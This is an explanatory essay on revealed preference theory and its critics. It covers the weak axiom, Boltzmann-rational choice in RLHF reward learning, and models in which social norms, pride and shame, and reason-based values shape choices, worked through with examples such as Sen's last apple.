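# Modelling revealed preferences as outputs of values, social norms and moral learning

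## What revealed preference assumes and what would replace it

Revealed preference is a method for inferring what people want from what they choose. If a shopper buys apples when pears are available for the same price, economists infer that the shopper prefers apples. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the method in 1938, when theories of consumer demand relied on utilities that nobody could measure with confidence. Economists use these inferences to predict demand and compare policies, and AI developers use a closely related method to train systems on human judgements.

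Economists who infer preferences from choices usually take a shopper's ranking of fruit as given. A rival view treats the ranking as the output of values, social norms, strategic considerations and learning. Values are the considerations, such as honesty or health, that a person treats as reasons for choosing. Social norms are shared rules that people expect others to follow and to approve of following. Strategic considerations include who is watching and how they will react. Learning changes the values themselves.

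### Choice functions and the weak axiom

A menu is the set of options from which a person chooses on one occasion. A choice function is a rule C that gives, for each menu S, the option or tied options C(S) that the person would choose, even if they have never faced that menu. Every chooser has a choice function, as the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Theory of Choice* point out. But a ranking explains a person's choices if and only if those choices satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, a person who ever chooses x when y is available never chooses y from a menu containing x without also choosing x.

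Two café customers show the difference.

| Menu | Ana orders | Ben orders |
|---|---|---|
| tea, coffee | tea | tea |
| tea, juice | tea | tea |
| coffee, juice | coffee | coffee |
| tea, coffee, juice | tea | coffee |

Ana's orders satisfy the axiom and fit the ranking tea, then coffee, then juice. Ben's orders violate it because he chooses tea over coffee when those are the only drinks, but coffee over tea when juice is also on the menu. No single ranking of the three drinks fits both of his choices.

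Ben need not be confused. Perhaps he only likes carefully made coffee, and takes fresh juice as a sign that the café makes its drinks with care. According to the MIT notes, the axiom assumes that people choose by comparing options in pairs, and that the menu doesn't change the preference behind those comparisons. The second assumption can fail when a chooser learns something from the menu, which is the notes' example, or when manners affect the choice, as with the economist Amartya Sen's guest who will not take the last apple in the bowl.

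With a finite number of options, a choice function satisfies the weak axiom exactly when some complete and transitive ranking generates it. A complete ranking covers every pair of options. In a transitive ranking, if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. To build the ranking from the choices, we rank x at least as high as y whenever the person would choose x from the pair. This ranking is complete because the person chooses something from every pair. To show that it is transitive, suppose x ranks at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, and the person is offered all three. By the axiom, if they choose z, they also choose y, and if they choose y, they also choose x. They therefore choose x in every case, and applying the axiom again shows that they would also choose x from the pair of x and z.

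A revealed preference is a ranking inferred from what a person chooses when other options are available. The axiom tests consistency, so Ana would pass it whether she ordered tea for the taste, on her doctor's advice or to please a colleague. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career ahead of relationships, and whose choices look the same whether they come from ambition or social pressure.

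### Utility, with and without noise

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for higher-ranked options. One way to do this is to count how many options each one is at least as good as, including itself. For Ana, that makes tea 3, coffee 2 and juice 1. The numbers 300, 2 and 1 would represent her ranking just as well, because only their order has any meaning. Scoring tea 3 and juice 1 therefore doesn't mean that tea is worth three times as much to her as juice.

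Real people sometimes order the juice. To allow for this, researchers in machine learning mostly use a model of noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(βU(c))

The probability that a person chooses option c rises exponentially with its utility U(c), or with its expected utility if the outcome is uncertain. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that choice is completely random at β = 0 and approaches perfect optimisation as β grows without limit. If Ana's utilities are 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for juice, then at β = 1 she orders tea about 67 per cent of the time, coffee 24 per cent and juice 9 per cent. At β = 5 she orders tea 99 per cent of the time.

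Unlike before, the gaps between utilities now matter: utilities of 300, 2 and 1 would make tea an almost certain choice. Choices still do not determine the overall scale of the utilities, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged.

The formula is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of a model's outputs and developers fit a reward function that makes those comparisons likely. Reward learning means inferring such a function from human choices so that an AI system can maximise it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes Boltzmann rationality as the standard model of human decisions, and notes that developers usually treat β as one fixed number for how noisy the feedback is overall.

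This kind of noise does not explain Ben's choices. Under the formula, the odds of tea against coffee are exp(β(U(tea) − U(coffee))), whether or not juice is available. The model therefore allows for an occasional lapse but not for a regular switch from tea to coffee whenever juice is on offer. It still assumes, in probabilistic form, that the menu does not change preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly that people depart from the optimum in systematic ways. For example, the framing of a question sways them, and losses weigh on them more than equal gains. Richer models of human error could in principle account for these effects. But they also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and a better model of error would leave that construction out. If someone always gives to charity under pressure, their choices are not noisy, and a developer who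 fitted the formula to those choices would record only a high utility for giving.

### The Edelman and Zhi-Xuan proposal

Joe Edelman, of the Meaning Alignment Institute, and Tan Zhi-Xuan, a researcher at MIT, drafted *Modeling Socially Embedded Agents & AI* to recruit scholars to a new field that would start from a different view of how people choose. They argue that microeconomics, game theory, social choice, mechanism design and welfare economics all assume that people's preferences arrive fully formed, without being shaped by shared values, norms or group identities. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, traces this assumption to Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 asked readers to imagine men sprung from the earth like mushrooms, already mature and with no ties to each other.

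Edelman and Zhi-Xuan state their remedy in one sentence. They write that "revealed preferences must be reformulated as exogenous", by which they mean as a function of underlying values, social norms and strategic considerations. The values are subject to moral learning, in which experience, evidence or reasons change a person's values or understanding of norms.

"Exogenous" is the wrong word, at least in economics, for preferences that depend on values, norms and strategy inside the model. Such preferences are endogenous because the model explains them, whereas it takes exogenous quantities from outside. Bowles uses the phrase "axiom of exogenous preferences" for the very assumption that Edelman and Zhi-Xuan attack. Perhaps they meant that preferences originate partly outside the individual, in society, which is true on their account, but an economist would read the sentence as a defence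 of fixed preferences. A later version of the document omits the sentence.

They want the change partly for a better description and partly for a different standard of benefit. They complain that as long as individual preferences are the standard, nobody can know better than anybody else, and a platform that has drawn its users into compulsive scrolling can count the scrolling as a service to them. But one can accept that norms and values cause people's preferences and still hold that satisfying those preferences is what makes life go well. Moving from the causal claim to the evaluative one requires an argument that some preferences have better origins than others, and the document hints at this argument but doesn't make it.

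In the later version, Edelman and Zhi-Xuan name two approaches. The more conservative one is to keep utility functions and add terms that carry information about norms and values. The other is to rebuild the theories with new representations of values and choices, new normative foundations, and new solution concepts (the rules theorists use to predict how an interaction will end).

The existing mathematics, including the Boltzmann formula, still works when terms are added to the utility function. But as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe, a modeller who puts no limits on the form of a utility function can explain any sequence of actions, for example by assigning a utility of one to exactly the sequence that occurred. A norm term that the modeller adjusts until it fits the choices has the same problem. The term needs evidence other than the choices themselves, such as a survey of what people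 think others approve of.

The case for rebuilding is that a utility function has no natural way to represent reasons. It can represent that someone ranks honest acts above dishonest ones, but not that the person values honesty because it makes trust possible. Edelman and colleagues therefore propose "thick models of value", which represent what values and norms are and how they justify choices, though they concede that the work is still mostly theoretical. For describing behaviour, the first route seems the sensible place to start, since it already yields predictions that an experiment could contradict.

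### Two equations

Edelman and Zhi-Xuan state their proposal in words. In symbols it comes to this:

(1) C_t(S_t) = F(S_t, V_t, N_t, B_t)

(2) V_{t+1} = G(V_t, E_t)

The first equation gives a person's choice in period t as a function F of the menu S, the person's values V, the social norms N in force and the person's beliefs B about others. B covers beliefs about what others do (descriptive beliefs), what they approve of (normative beliefs) and how they will respond, so it includes strategic considerations. Norms and beliefs need separate symbols because people can be mistaken about what others think, and because some people follow a rule even when nobody is looking. The second equation gives the person's values in the next period as a function G of present values and experience E, which includes evidence and arguments.

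Standard theory is the special case in which the first equation omits N and B, the values in V supply one fixed ranking, and G returns V unchanged. Choices then follow from the menu and that ranking.

The word "endogenous" can apply at either level. In equation (1) the ranking is endogenous even if the person's values never change, because a new norm or a new audience can reorder the options. In equation (2) the values are endogenous as well. Bowles is mostly concerned with the second level. He defines preferences as reasons for behaviour, including values, and insists on separating an institution's effect on those reasons from its effect on incentives and constraints. His criterion is whether the change carries over to other settings. Suppose an employer posts a list of everyone who gave to the office charity, and an employee starts giving. If the employee stops after moving to a firm with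 no list, only the inputs to equation (1) had changed. Continued giving there, with nobody to impress, would be evidence of a change in V.

Equation (2) does not specify whether the new values are better than the old. Advertising and addiction are experiences too, and G may well respond to them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), a paper in machine-learning theory, adds improvement as a separate assumption. Its chooser follows the noisily rational (Boltzmann) formula but uses a current estimate of the reward, R̂_t, in place of the true reward R*. The paper assumes that the total error over T periods grows no faster than T^α, for some α between 0 and 1, so the average error per period shrinks towards zero. The separate assumption is needed because the Boltzmann formula describes imperfect optimisation and does not include learning.

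A fixed R* is reasonable when a person is learning which restaurants are good, but it is a strong assumption for moral learning, since it presupposes a correct and already settled set of values for the learner to approach. Equation (2) is equally compatible with that view and with values that change without approaching a fixed target.

### The donor who would rather not be asked

A choice can leave out a lot about the person who makes it. For example, a fundraiser asks someone for a donation. Giving costs the donor 10 and brings satisfaction at having helped, worth 6. Refusing costs nothing but causes shame equivalent to a loss of 5.

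| Situation | Money | Satisfaction | Shame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked, gives | −10 | 6 | 0 | −4 |
| Asked, refuses | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Not asked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once asked, the donor prefers giving (−4) to refusing (−5), and so gives, but would rather not have been asked at all (0). In terms of equation (1), the satisfaction comes from the donor's values, while the shame comes from a norm of giving when asked, together with a belief about what the solicitor will think.

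DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, built a model of this form for a door-to-door field experiment. Their donor's utility is the value of private consumption plus the value of giving, minus the disutility of social pressure. This disutility is greatest for a donor who gives nothing, falls steadily as the gift grows, and is zero once the gift reaches a certain size. A person who is out when the solicitor comes to the door experiences none.

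An observer can correctly infer from the gift that the donor ranks giving above refusing, and the donor's behaviour breaks no axiom. But the observer cannot infer whether the request did the donor any good. A second donor might feel no shame and get 12 in satisfaction from the same gift of 10. This donor also gives when asked, because giving yields a total of 2 and refusing yields 0. The two donors behave identically, yet the request leaves the first 4 worse off and the second 2 better off.

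Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) turned this into a general result in *Choices, situations, and happiness*. If well-being can depend on the menu as well as on the option chosen, then any pattern of rational choices is consistent with any menu being the one that makes the person happiest. They call the theorem trivial, because adding 100 to the well-being of every option on one menu makes that menu far better to face without changing what the person chooses from it. One of their illustrations is a person who always shares but may do so only out of guilt. They do not conclude that economists should give up on choice data. In many settings it is safe to assume that menus have no effect of their own, but choices cannot confirm that assumption.

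Letting the donor choose whether to be asked reveals the donor's reluctance only if avoiding the solicitor causes no shame. In that case, with the numbers above, the reluctant donor leaves before the solicitor arrives and gets 0 instead of −4. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, consider people who incur a penalty whenever they pass up the most virtuous outcome available to them, however they do so. Such a donor feels the same 5 units of shame for avoiding the solicitor as for refusing in person, and so compares −5 with −4, stays and gives.

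Some studies, including DellaVigna and colleagues', measure the burden of a request by what people will give up to avoid it. These studies have to assume that avoidance carries no such penalty. Bernheim and colleagues prove that this assumption cannot be tested with standard choice data, and that every welfare measure based on such data alone depends on it. For a donor who feels the shame either way, the total is 0 only if somebody else sends the solicitor to another street, and the donor's choices cannot reveal how welcome that would be.

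## Social norms as limits on what may be chosen

The donor at the door followed a norm and still satisfied the weak axiom. Other norms lead people to violate it, such as the norm that a guest should not take the last apple. Sen (1993) used this example in *Internal Consistency of Choice* to argue that choices alone can never show whether a person is consistent.

### The last apple

A fruit basket reaches a dinner guest with one apple in it. The guest would like the apple but thinks it rude to take the last one, and so takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, the guest would have taken one:

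C({nothing, apple 1}) = nothing

C({nothing, apple 1, apple 2}) = apple 1

When the basket holds two apples, the guest takes apple 1 rather than nothing. Under the weak axiom, the guest should then never turn down apple 1 and take nothing, but does so when it is the only apple. The choices also violate the weaker contraction condition, under which someone who chooses an option from a menu should also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it. No ranking of the three options, even a circular one, can produce these choices.

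Nobody would call the guest confused. But someone alone in their kitchen who ignores a single apple in the bowl and eats one whenever there are two would be puzzling, because they have nobody to leave the apple for. The two people have the same choice function but different reasons, which a choice function does not contain. Sen concludes that the idea of internal consistency is "essentially confused". To tell whether choices are consistent, we have to refer to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

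Sen also applied the argument to groups. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that no rule for combining individual rankings into a social ranking meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Arrow implicitly assumed that this social ranking does not depend on the menu. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) states this assumption as an explicit axiom: removing some alternatives does not change how a planner evaluates the rest. Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem needs no consistency condition on social choice, so dropping internal consistency is not enough to avoid its conclusion.

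### Tea and cocaine

In another of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and they accept. Had the acquaintance offered cocaine as well, they would have stayed at home:

C({tea, home}) = tea

C({tea, cocaine, home}) = home

The choices follow the same pattern as in the apple example, but here the menu also gives the person information about the host. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, describe Bossert's earlier way of explaining such choices with a fixed ranking. It separates what a person picks from what they get. Picking "tea" can lead to tea in a house where people take cocaine or to tea in a house where they don't. Suppose the person ranks tea in a cocaine-free house first, then staying at home, then tea in a house with cocaine, and cocaine last. When the host offers only tea, the person doesn't know which kind of house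 it is and picks tea despite the risk. Once the host mentions cocaine, picking tea can only lead to the third-ranked outcome, so the person prefers to stay at home.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, explain how the examples differ. We can state the aim of avoiding drug users without mentioning any menu, and the menu only provides evidence about whether going to tea would meet that aim. But we cannot state the rule against taking the last apple without saying what else is in the basket. This suggests testing a case by giving the person the information beforehand. Someone who already knew about the cocaine would turn down a plain invitation to tea, so the reversal would disappear. The apple reversal would remain, because learning more about how the apple tastes would not make it polite to take.

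Ben's case is like the tea drinker's, because he took the juice as a clue about the café. In equation (1), the offer of cocaine affects choice through the person's beliefs B, and the last apple affects it through the norms N.

### Choosing the best permitted option

Bossert and Suzumura argue that revealed preference can accommodate the apple example if the guest picks the best option that manners permit. Sen had similarly suggested in 1997, in work related to his idea of commitment, that a person first narrows the menu to a permissible set and then looks for the best option in it. Bossert and Suzumura worked out what an observer could infer from such a person's choices, in a theory they call norm-conditional rationalizability.

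A norm can be represented as a set N of pairs (S, y), where S is a menu and y is an option that the norm forbids anyone to choose from S. For example, let S be a basket with one apple and T a basket with two. The rule against taking the last apple puts the pair (S, apple 1) into N, but no pair containing T.

The options that the norm leaves open on a menu form its admissible set, A(S). Bossert and Suzumura assume that every menu has at least one admissible option and that people only choose admissible ones. A choice function is then rationalizable, given N, if there is a relation R, read as "at least as good as", such that on every menu:

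x ∈ C(S) if and only if x ∈ A(S) and x R y for every y ∈ A(S)

The person chooses exactly the permitted options that are at least as good as every other permitted option. They do not compare these with options that the norm rules out.

When someone chooses x, an observer can therefore infer only that x is at least as good for them as every admissible option, not that it is at least as good as everything on the menu. Bossert and Suzumura call this modified revealed preference relation R_C.

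| | One apple (S) | Two apples (T) |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | apple 1 | no option |
| Admissible set | nothing | nothing, apple 1, apple 2 |
| Guest takes | nothing | apple 1 |
| What the choice reveals | no comparison with apple 1 | apple 1 is at least as good as nothing and as apple 2 |

A coherence axiom replaces the weak axiom. It requires a person to choose an admissible option from a menu if that option is at least as good under R_C as every admissible option on the menu. The guest's choices satisfy this axiom. In S, the guest takes nothing, which is the only admissible option. In T, only apple 1 is at least as good under R_C as all three options, and the guest takes it. If N were empty, the guest's choices would violate the axiom. The choice from T would still reveal that apple 1 is at least as good as nothing, and both would now be admissible in S, so the guest would have to take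 apple 1 there too.

Bossert and Suzumura's Theorem 1 states that a choice function is rationalizable given N if and only if it satisfies the coherence axiom. Any relation R that rationalizes the choices must include every comparison in R_C, because a chosen option has to be at least as good as the admissible alternatives. So if R_C ranks x at least as high as every admissible option, R does too, and the person must choose x, as coherence requires. Conversely, if the choices are coherent, R_C itself rationalizes them. By definition it ranks each chosen option at least as high as every admissible one, and by coherence it does so for no option that the person passed over.

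The relation in Theorem 1 may be incomplete or intransitive. To get a full ranking, Bossert and Suzumura strengthen the axiom by adding to R_C every comparison that follows from a chain of others. The guest's choices also satisfy this stronger axiom, and any ranking that puts apple 1 on top will fit them. An observer who saw only the basket with one apple and didn't know about the norm would have inferred that the guest preferred taking nothing to taking the apple.

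Even when a norm is known, we can test whether it explains a person's choices. Suppose the norm forbids taking the last fruit of any kind. A guest takes nothing from a tray with two apples, but takes apple 1 when the tray also has a single pear. The norm rules out the pear, so the admissible options are the same on both trays. The choice from the tray with the pear implies that apple 1 is at least as good as every other admissible option, so by coherence the guest should have taken it from the other tray too. Since the guest did not, this norm cannot explain the choices.

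### When any choice fits some norm

Bossert and Suzumura wanted a method that could handle any norm, so they place no restriction on where the forbidden pairs come from. They criticise an earlier model by Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner for building in one rule, roughly that a person should never take the single best item. Under that rule, a guest who prefers apples and is offered a basket with an apple and an orange would have to take the orange, even if everybody else at the table prefers oranges.

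This generality has a cost, which follows directly from their definitions. Suppose someone rolls a die to decide what to choose from each menu. We can rationalize the results in three steps:

1. For every menu S, put into N each pair (S, y) where y is an option that the person did not choose from S.
2. The admissible set of each menu is then the set of options that the person did choose, so A(S) = C(S).
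3. Let the person be indifferent among all options, so that x R y holds for every x and y.

Every chosen option is now admissible and at least as good as every other admissible option, and no unchosen option is admissible, so the definition holds on every menu. Universal indifference is also a complete and transitive ranking, so the die-roller's choices satisfy even the stronger version of the theory. If N may be anything, no choices could count against the theory.

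The same freedom makes the guest's preference uncertain. Suppose the norm is instead that a guest should accept something when the host has plenty. This norm forbids taking nothing from T, which has two apples, but permits either choice from S, which has one. Someone who ranks nothing first, apple 1 second and apple 2 third would then take nothing from S and apple 1 from T, just as Sen's guest does. A guest who likes apples but leaves the last one out of politeness therefore makes the same choices from both baskets as a guest who dislikes apples but eats one out of politeness.

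Like a norm term in a utility function, N therefore needs evidence other than the choices, such as other people's ratings of how appropriate each action is. A modeller can also restrict the form a norm may take. The rule "Never take the last fruit of its kind" applies to plums and to trays no guest has seen yet, whereas a list of forbidden pairs compiled after the event cannot be used to predict choices from a new tray.

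### Describing the options differently

Another reply to Sen keeps the weak axiom but changes the list of options. On this view, taking the last apple is a different option from taking an apple while leaving another, so it was a mistake to count apple 1 as the same option in both baskets. Suppose the guest ranks taking an apple and leaving one first, taking nothing second, and taking the last apple third. This ordinary ranking produces exactly the choices in Sen's example.

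Dowding (2002), in *Revealed Preference and External Reference*, grants that we have to look at people's motives to discover whether they are inconsistent, but argues that this makes the standard account of utility and revealed preference necessary for explaining people's actions by their intentions. The apple example shows why one might think so. To explain the guest's behaviour by good manners, we have to say what the guest took the options to be and then show that the guest chose the best of them, which is what the standard theory does. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) similarly concedes that the theory needs some assumptions about a person's mental states to settle which options the person is choosing between, but holds that preference itself can remain a pattern in behaviour.

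I think the concession is larger than it looks, because the way the options are described can be enough to make any choices consistent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider what happens if each description includes the whole menu, so that "apple 1 from a basket of one" and "apple 1 from a basket of two" are different options. No option then appears on more than one menu, so no choices could violate the weak axiom, even those made by rolling a die.

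Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose a middle course, in which the modeller specifies, for each option, the menus on which choosing it amounts to the same thing. For Sen's guest, taking apple 1 from a basket of two is the same as taking it from a basket of three, but not from a basket of one. Treating all menus alike gives standard theory, while treating every menu as different gives a theory that rules nothing out. Bossert and Suzumura's model is a special case. But nobody can decide which menus to treat alike without already knowing what the guest cares about, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that their framework supports Sen's point. When someone's choices violate the axiom, either the person is incoherent or the modeller has described the options wrongly, and we cannot tell which from the choices alone.

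Philosophers have tried to limit redescription with rules about when two outcomes count as different. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) review several in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* Under John Broome's rule, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier objected that an observer can always supply a reason that would make someone's choices rational, even if the person did not choose for that reason. The person in the kitchen, for example, might not have been thinking about manners. Under an alternative rule, two outcomes count as different only if the person actually prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin favour this rule, although they see difficulties in applying it. In the apple example, we can at least ask the guest. Wolfgang Schwarz, commenting on their paper, would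 rather keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and constrain the utility function.

Baccelli and Mongin also object that redescription rescues the axioms too easily. After redescription, neither basket's menu contains the other's, so the contraction condition does not apply to the guest's choices. The version of the condition that they adapt to Bossert and Suzumura's norms does not apply either, because apple 1 is not admissible in the small basket. They would like the principle to imply what the guest does, not merely permit it.

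The complaint is correct for the two baskets, because the norm permits only one choice from the basket with one apple, so consistency cannot restrict that choice further. It has less force once the same norm covers more menus, because the adapted condition then makes predictions that could turn out false. If the guest takes apple 1 from a basket of three, for example, the condition requires the guest to take it from a basket of two as well, since apple 1 is admissible in both and the smaller basket adds no new option.

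### Norms that people can break

In Bossert and Suzumura's model, nobody ever breaks a norm. Bhattacharyya and colleagues find this implausible, and give the example of a guest who is extremely fond of mangoes and has not eaten one for five years. This guest may take the last mango from a tray but would leave the last pear. To allow for this, a model has to treat the norm as a reason that other reasons can outweigh.

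Saruya and Yagasaki (2024), in *Norms and Emotions*, derive this cost from pride and shame. In their model, a person first chooses a menu in private and then chooses an option from it in public. A simplified version gives the utility of choosing x from menu A as

U(x; A) = u(x) − max{w(r) − w(x), 0} + β max{w(x) − w(r), 0}

Here u(x) is how much the person likes x in private, and w(x) represents their normative beliefs, meaning how admirable they think others find x. The reference option r comes from their descriptive beliefs, and is the option on the menu they think other people typically choose. The person feels shame when they choose a less admirable option than r, and pride when they choose a more admirable one. The number β is the weight of pride relative to shame, and is unrelated to the β in the Boltzmann formula.

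For example, suppose refusing to donate is worth 3 to someone in private and giving is worth 0. The person rates the admirability of refusing at 0 and of giving at 4, and β is 0.5.

| What the person believes | Utility of refusing | Utility of giving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people refuse | 3 | 2 | refuse |
| Most people give | −1 | 0 | give |
| Most people refuse, but giving scores 8 for admirability | 3 | 4 | give |

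The person gives to avoid shame in the second case and to feel proud in the third. Choices between menus can separate the two motives. A menu with refusing as its only option is worth 3, since it gives no reason for pride or shame. Choosing in private, the person in the second case would prefer that menu to being asked, which is worth 0, while the person in the third case would rather be asked, which is worth 4.

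Saruya and Yagasaki also use choices between menus to infer the reference option. Suppose someone gives whether or not they have the option to refuse, but prefers to have it. The option must then add to their pride in giving, which happens only if they compare themselves with people who refuse. This inference holds only if choosing a menu in private causes no shame, but Bernheim and colleagues' donor is ashamed to avoid the solicitor.

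The score w gives an option does not depend on the rest of the menu. To model a norm that taking an apple is rude only when it is the last one, a modeller would therefore still have to list "the last apple" as a separate option. The pride-shame model allows people to break norms, but modellers still need to describe the options well.

### Standards that depend on the menu

In Borah and Garg's *Reference-dependent self-control* (2022), the menu determines what is acceptable. The chooser has a temptation ranking and a commitment ranking, which reflects what they think they should choose. From any menu with at least two options, the person discards one or more of the worst by the commitment ranking, then takes the most tempting of the rest. The standard depends on the best and worst options on the menu by the commitment ranking. If both are at least as good on a second menu as on the first,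 any option on both menus that the person discards from the first must also be discarded from the second.

Borah and Garg illustrate this with an experiment by Sharpe, Staelin and Huber (2008), who offered people soft drinks of 16, 21 and 32 ounces, then added either a 44-ounce or a 12-ounce drink to the menu. With the 44-ounce drink added, 28 per cent of those who chose the 32-ounce drink had chosen the 21-ounce drink from the original menu. With the 12-ounce drink added, 23 per cent of those who chose the 16-ounce drink had chosen the 21-ounce drink before. In the model, the 44-ounce drink makes 32 ounces seem acceptable, and the 12-ounce drink makes 21 ounces seem excessive.

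These choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), which Borah and Garg replace with an axiom they call "WARP with norms". Suppose someone takes a large drink from a menu that also has a medium one, but would take the medium drink if those two were the only options. The choice from the pair shows that medium is higher in the commitment ranking. The person discards options from the bottom of that ranking up, so if large was acceptable on the original menu, medium was too, and large must be more tempting. The axiom then rules out choosing medium from any other menu where an observer can show that large is acceptable. The observer can show this with a menu whose standard is at least as strict and on which large is still acceptable. Borah and Garg prove that a choice function satisfies the axiom if and only if some pair of rankings and a rule for discarding options generate that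 function.

This model rules out many patterns of choice that an unrestricted N would allow. Someone who chooses small over medium and medium over large must also choose small over large. An option that loses to each of the others in pairwise choices also cannot be chosen from a larger menu. Someone who chose at random would soon break one of these conditions.

*Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (2023) applies a similar restriction to how often people choose each way of dividing money. It infers a personal-norm ranking from how much the presence of an option lowers the probability of more selfish choices. This requires that people choose every option on a menu with positive probability, even options that are worse both for them and by their own norms. The paper acknowledges that this assumption may seem extreme.

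Restrictions like these make a model testable without a survey of norms, but they do not establish that a norm influences the choices. Borah and Garg infer the commitment ranking directly from choices between pairs, since their chooser always discards the worse of two options. The model would therefore treat someone who always gives in to temptation and takes the large drink over the small one as believing that they should drink more. The model can also reproduce Sen's last-apple example. Suppose the commitment ranking, from best to worst, is nothing, apple 1, apple 2, and apple 1 is more tempting than nothing. With only apple 1 in the basket, the guest discards it and takes nothing. With both apples there, the guest can discard only apple 2 and then takes apple 1. Sen's guest makes the same choices, but in this model apple 1 becomes acceptable because apple 2 is worse, not because an apple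 will be left for somebody else.

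## Values as the reasons behind preferences

A model made only of options and rankings, like Borah and Garg's, cannot represent a reason such as "this leaves an apple for somebody else". Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, build a model that can. They point out that we learn very little if a teacher, asked why she didn't go into banking, says "I preferred teaching". We learn more if she says she sees teaching as a way to contribute to society and banking as a way to make money, and that contributing matters more to her.

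### Properties and the ranking of bundles

In this model, a person sees each option as a bundle of properties and chooses the option whose bundle they rank highest. Only the properties that motivate the person at the time affect this ranking. Someone buying yoghurt may care whether it is low in fat but ignore whether the producer farms sustainably.

Each choice takes place in a context K, which supplies the menu and may include other circumstances, such as background music or a default option. A property is a feature of an option in a context, so formally it picks out a set of option-context pairs (x, K). An option property, such as "low-fat", belongs to the option whatever the context. A context property, such as "music is playing", holds for every option in a context or for none. A relational property depends on both the option and the context. "Not the last apple in the basket" is relational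 because an apple has this property in a basket of two but not in a basket of one.

The modeller begins with a set P of properties that might matter, and P(x, K) is the set of those that option x has in context K. Dietrich and List then explain a person's choices with two objects, which together they call a reasons structure:

- M(K) is the set of properties that motivate the person in context K.
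- ≥ is a fundamental preference relation, which ranks bundles of properties and stays the same in every context.

The person perceives option x as the bundle x_K = P(x, K) ∩ M(K), which contains the motivating properties that x has. They choose

C(K) = {x on the menu : x_K ≥ y_K for every y on the menu}

If two contexts have the same context properties, M must be the same in both. A modeller who thinks that someone cared about health on Monday but not on Tuesday therefore has to identify a difference in context properties between the two days. In equation (1), the values V would include both the ranking of bundles and the rule M, which determines which considerations count in each context.

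### A lunch that reverses

Carla eats at a canteen that serves three dishes.

| Dish | Filling | Healthy | Cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie | yes | no | yes |
| Curry | yes | yes | no |
| Salad | no | yes | yes |

On some days the canteen prints calorie counts on the menu, which is a context property. On days without the counts, the properties that motivate Carla are "filling" and "cheap". On days with them, they are "healthy" and "cheap". Her fundamental ranking contains two chains:

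{filling, cheap} > {filling} > {cheap}

{healthy, cheap} > {healthy} > {cheap}

| Dish | What Carla sees without counts | Rank | What Carla sees with counts | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pie | filling, cheap | 1 | cheap | 3 |
| Curry | filling | 2 | healthy | 2 |
| Salad | cheap | 3 | healthy, cheap | 1 |

The counts reverse her preference, although her ranking of bundles hasn't changed. An observer who recorded only the dishes on offer would conclude that she violates the weak axiom, because she chooses pie on some days and salad on others from the same menu. Dietrich and List (2012) use the same idea in *Where do preferences come from?* to model lasting changes of preference.

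Now suppose the canteen adds sushi, which is healthy but neither filling nor cheap. Standard theory cannot predict whether Carla will choose it, because a ranking of pie, curry and salad does not include sushi. But suppose an observer has seen what she takes from every combination of the old dishes, with and without the counts. If the canteen offers only sushi and pie on a day with counts, Carla sees a healthy dish and a cheap one, as she did when she chose curry over pie, so the model predicts that she will take the sushi. On a day without counts, sushi has none of the properties that motivate her. She has never faced a dish like that, so her past choices support no prediction.

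Dietrich and List define three ways of predicting, which differ in how closely a new context must resemble an old one. The cautious predictor requires the new menu to offer exactly the same full bundles as some old menu, so it makes no prediction about sushi. The semi-courageous predictor compares only the motivating properties, if the context properties match, and yields the prediction above. The courageous predictor also disregards context properties that have never affected what motivates the person, so it would give the same prediction if the canteen started playing music.

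Bolder predictions require stronger assumptions. A courageous prediction is reliable only if the explanation that fits Carla's past choices also holds for the new ones, and no further property of the context affects M. For example, the prediction may fail if music makes her forget about her health.

### Politeness as a property

Dietrich and List give the example of guests choosing from a fruit basket, where a fruit is "polite" if it is not the last of its kind. Pauline cares about politeness first and size second, so she ranks {small, polite} above {big}. Offered two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple. William has the same ranking, but the smell of chocolate makes him forget about politeness. He takes an apple from the same basket, but chooses the big banana if someone adds a small chocolate-covered pear.

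If every polite bundle ranks above every impolite one, as for Pauline, the guest never breaks the norm while a polite option is available, as in Bossert and Suzumura's model. But the ranking can also put {mango} above {polite} and {polite} above {pear}, in which case the guest would take the last mango but leave the last pear.

Dietrich and List suggest that caring about relational properties often reflects sophisticated rationality, as with Pauline, while motives that shift with the surroundings often reflect bounded rationality. They present this only as a tendency. Carla's calorie counts, for example, may well improve her decisions.

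### What the model requires of choices

Dietrich and List's Theorem 1 states that some reasons structure generates a person's choices if and only if the choices satisfy two conditions, both relative to the chosen set P.

For a set of properties to explain a person's choices, the person must treat options with the same properties alike, choosing both or neither. If the canteen serves a beef pie and a chicken pie, both filling, cheap and unhealthy, and Carla takes only the beef pie, then these properties cannot explain her choice, and something else about beef must matter to her.

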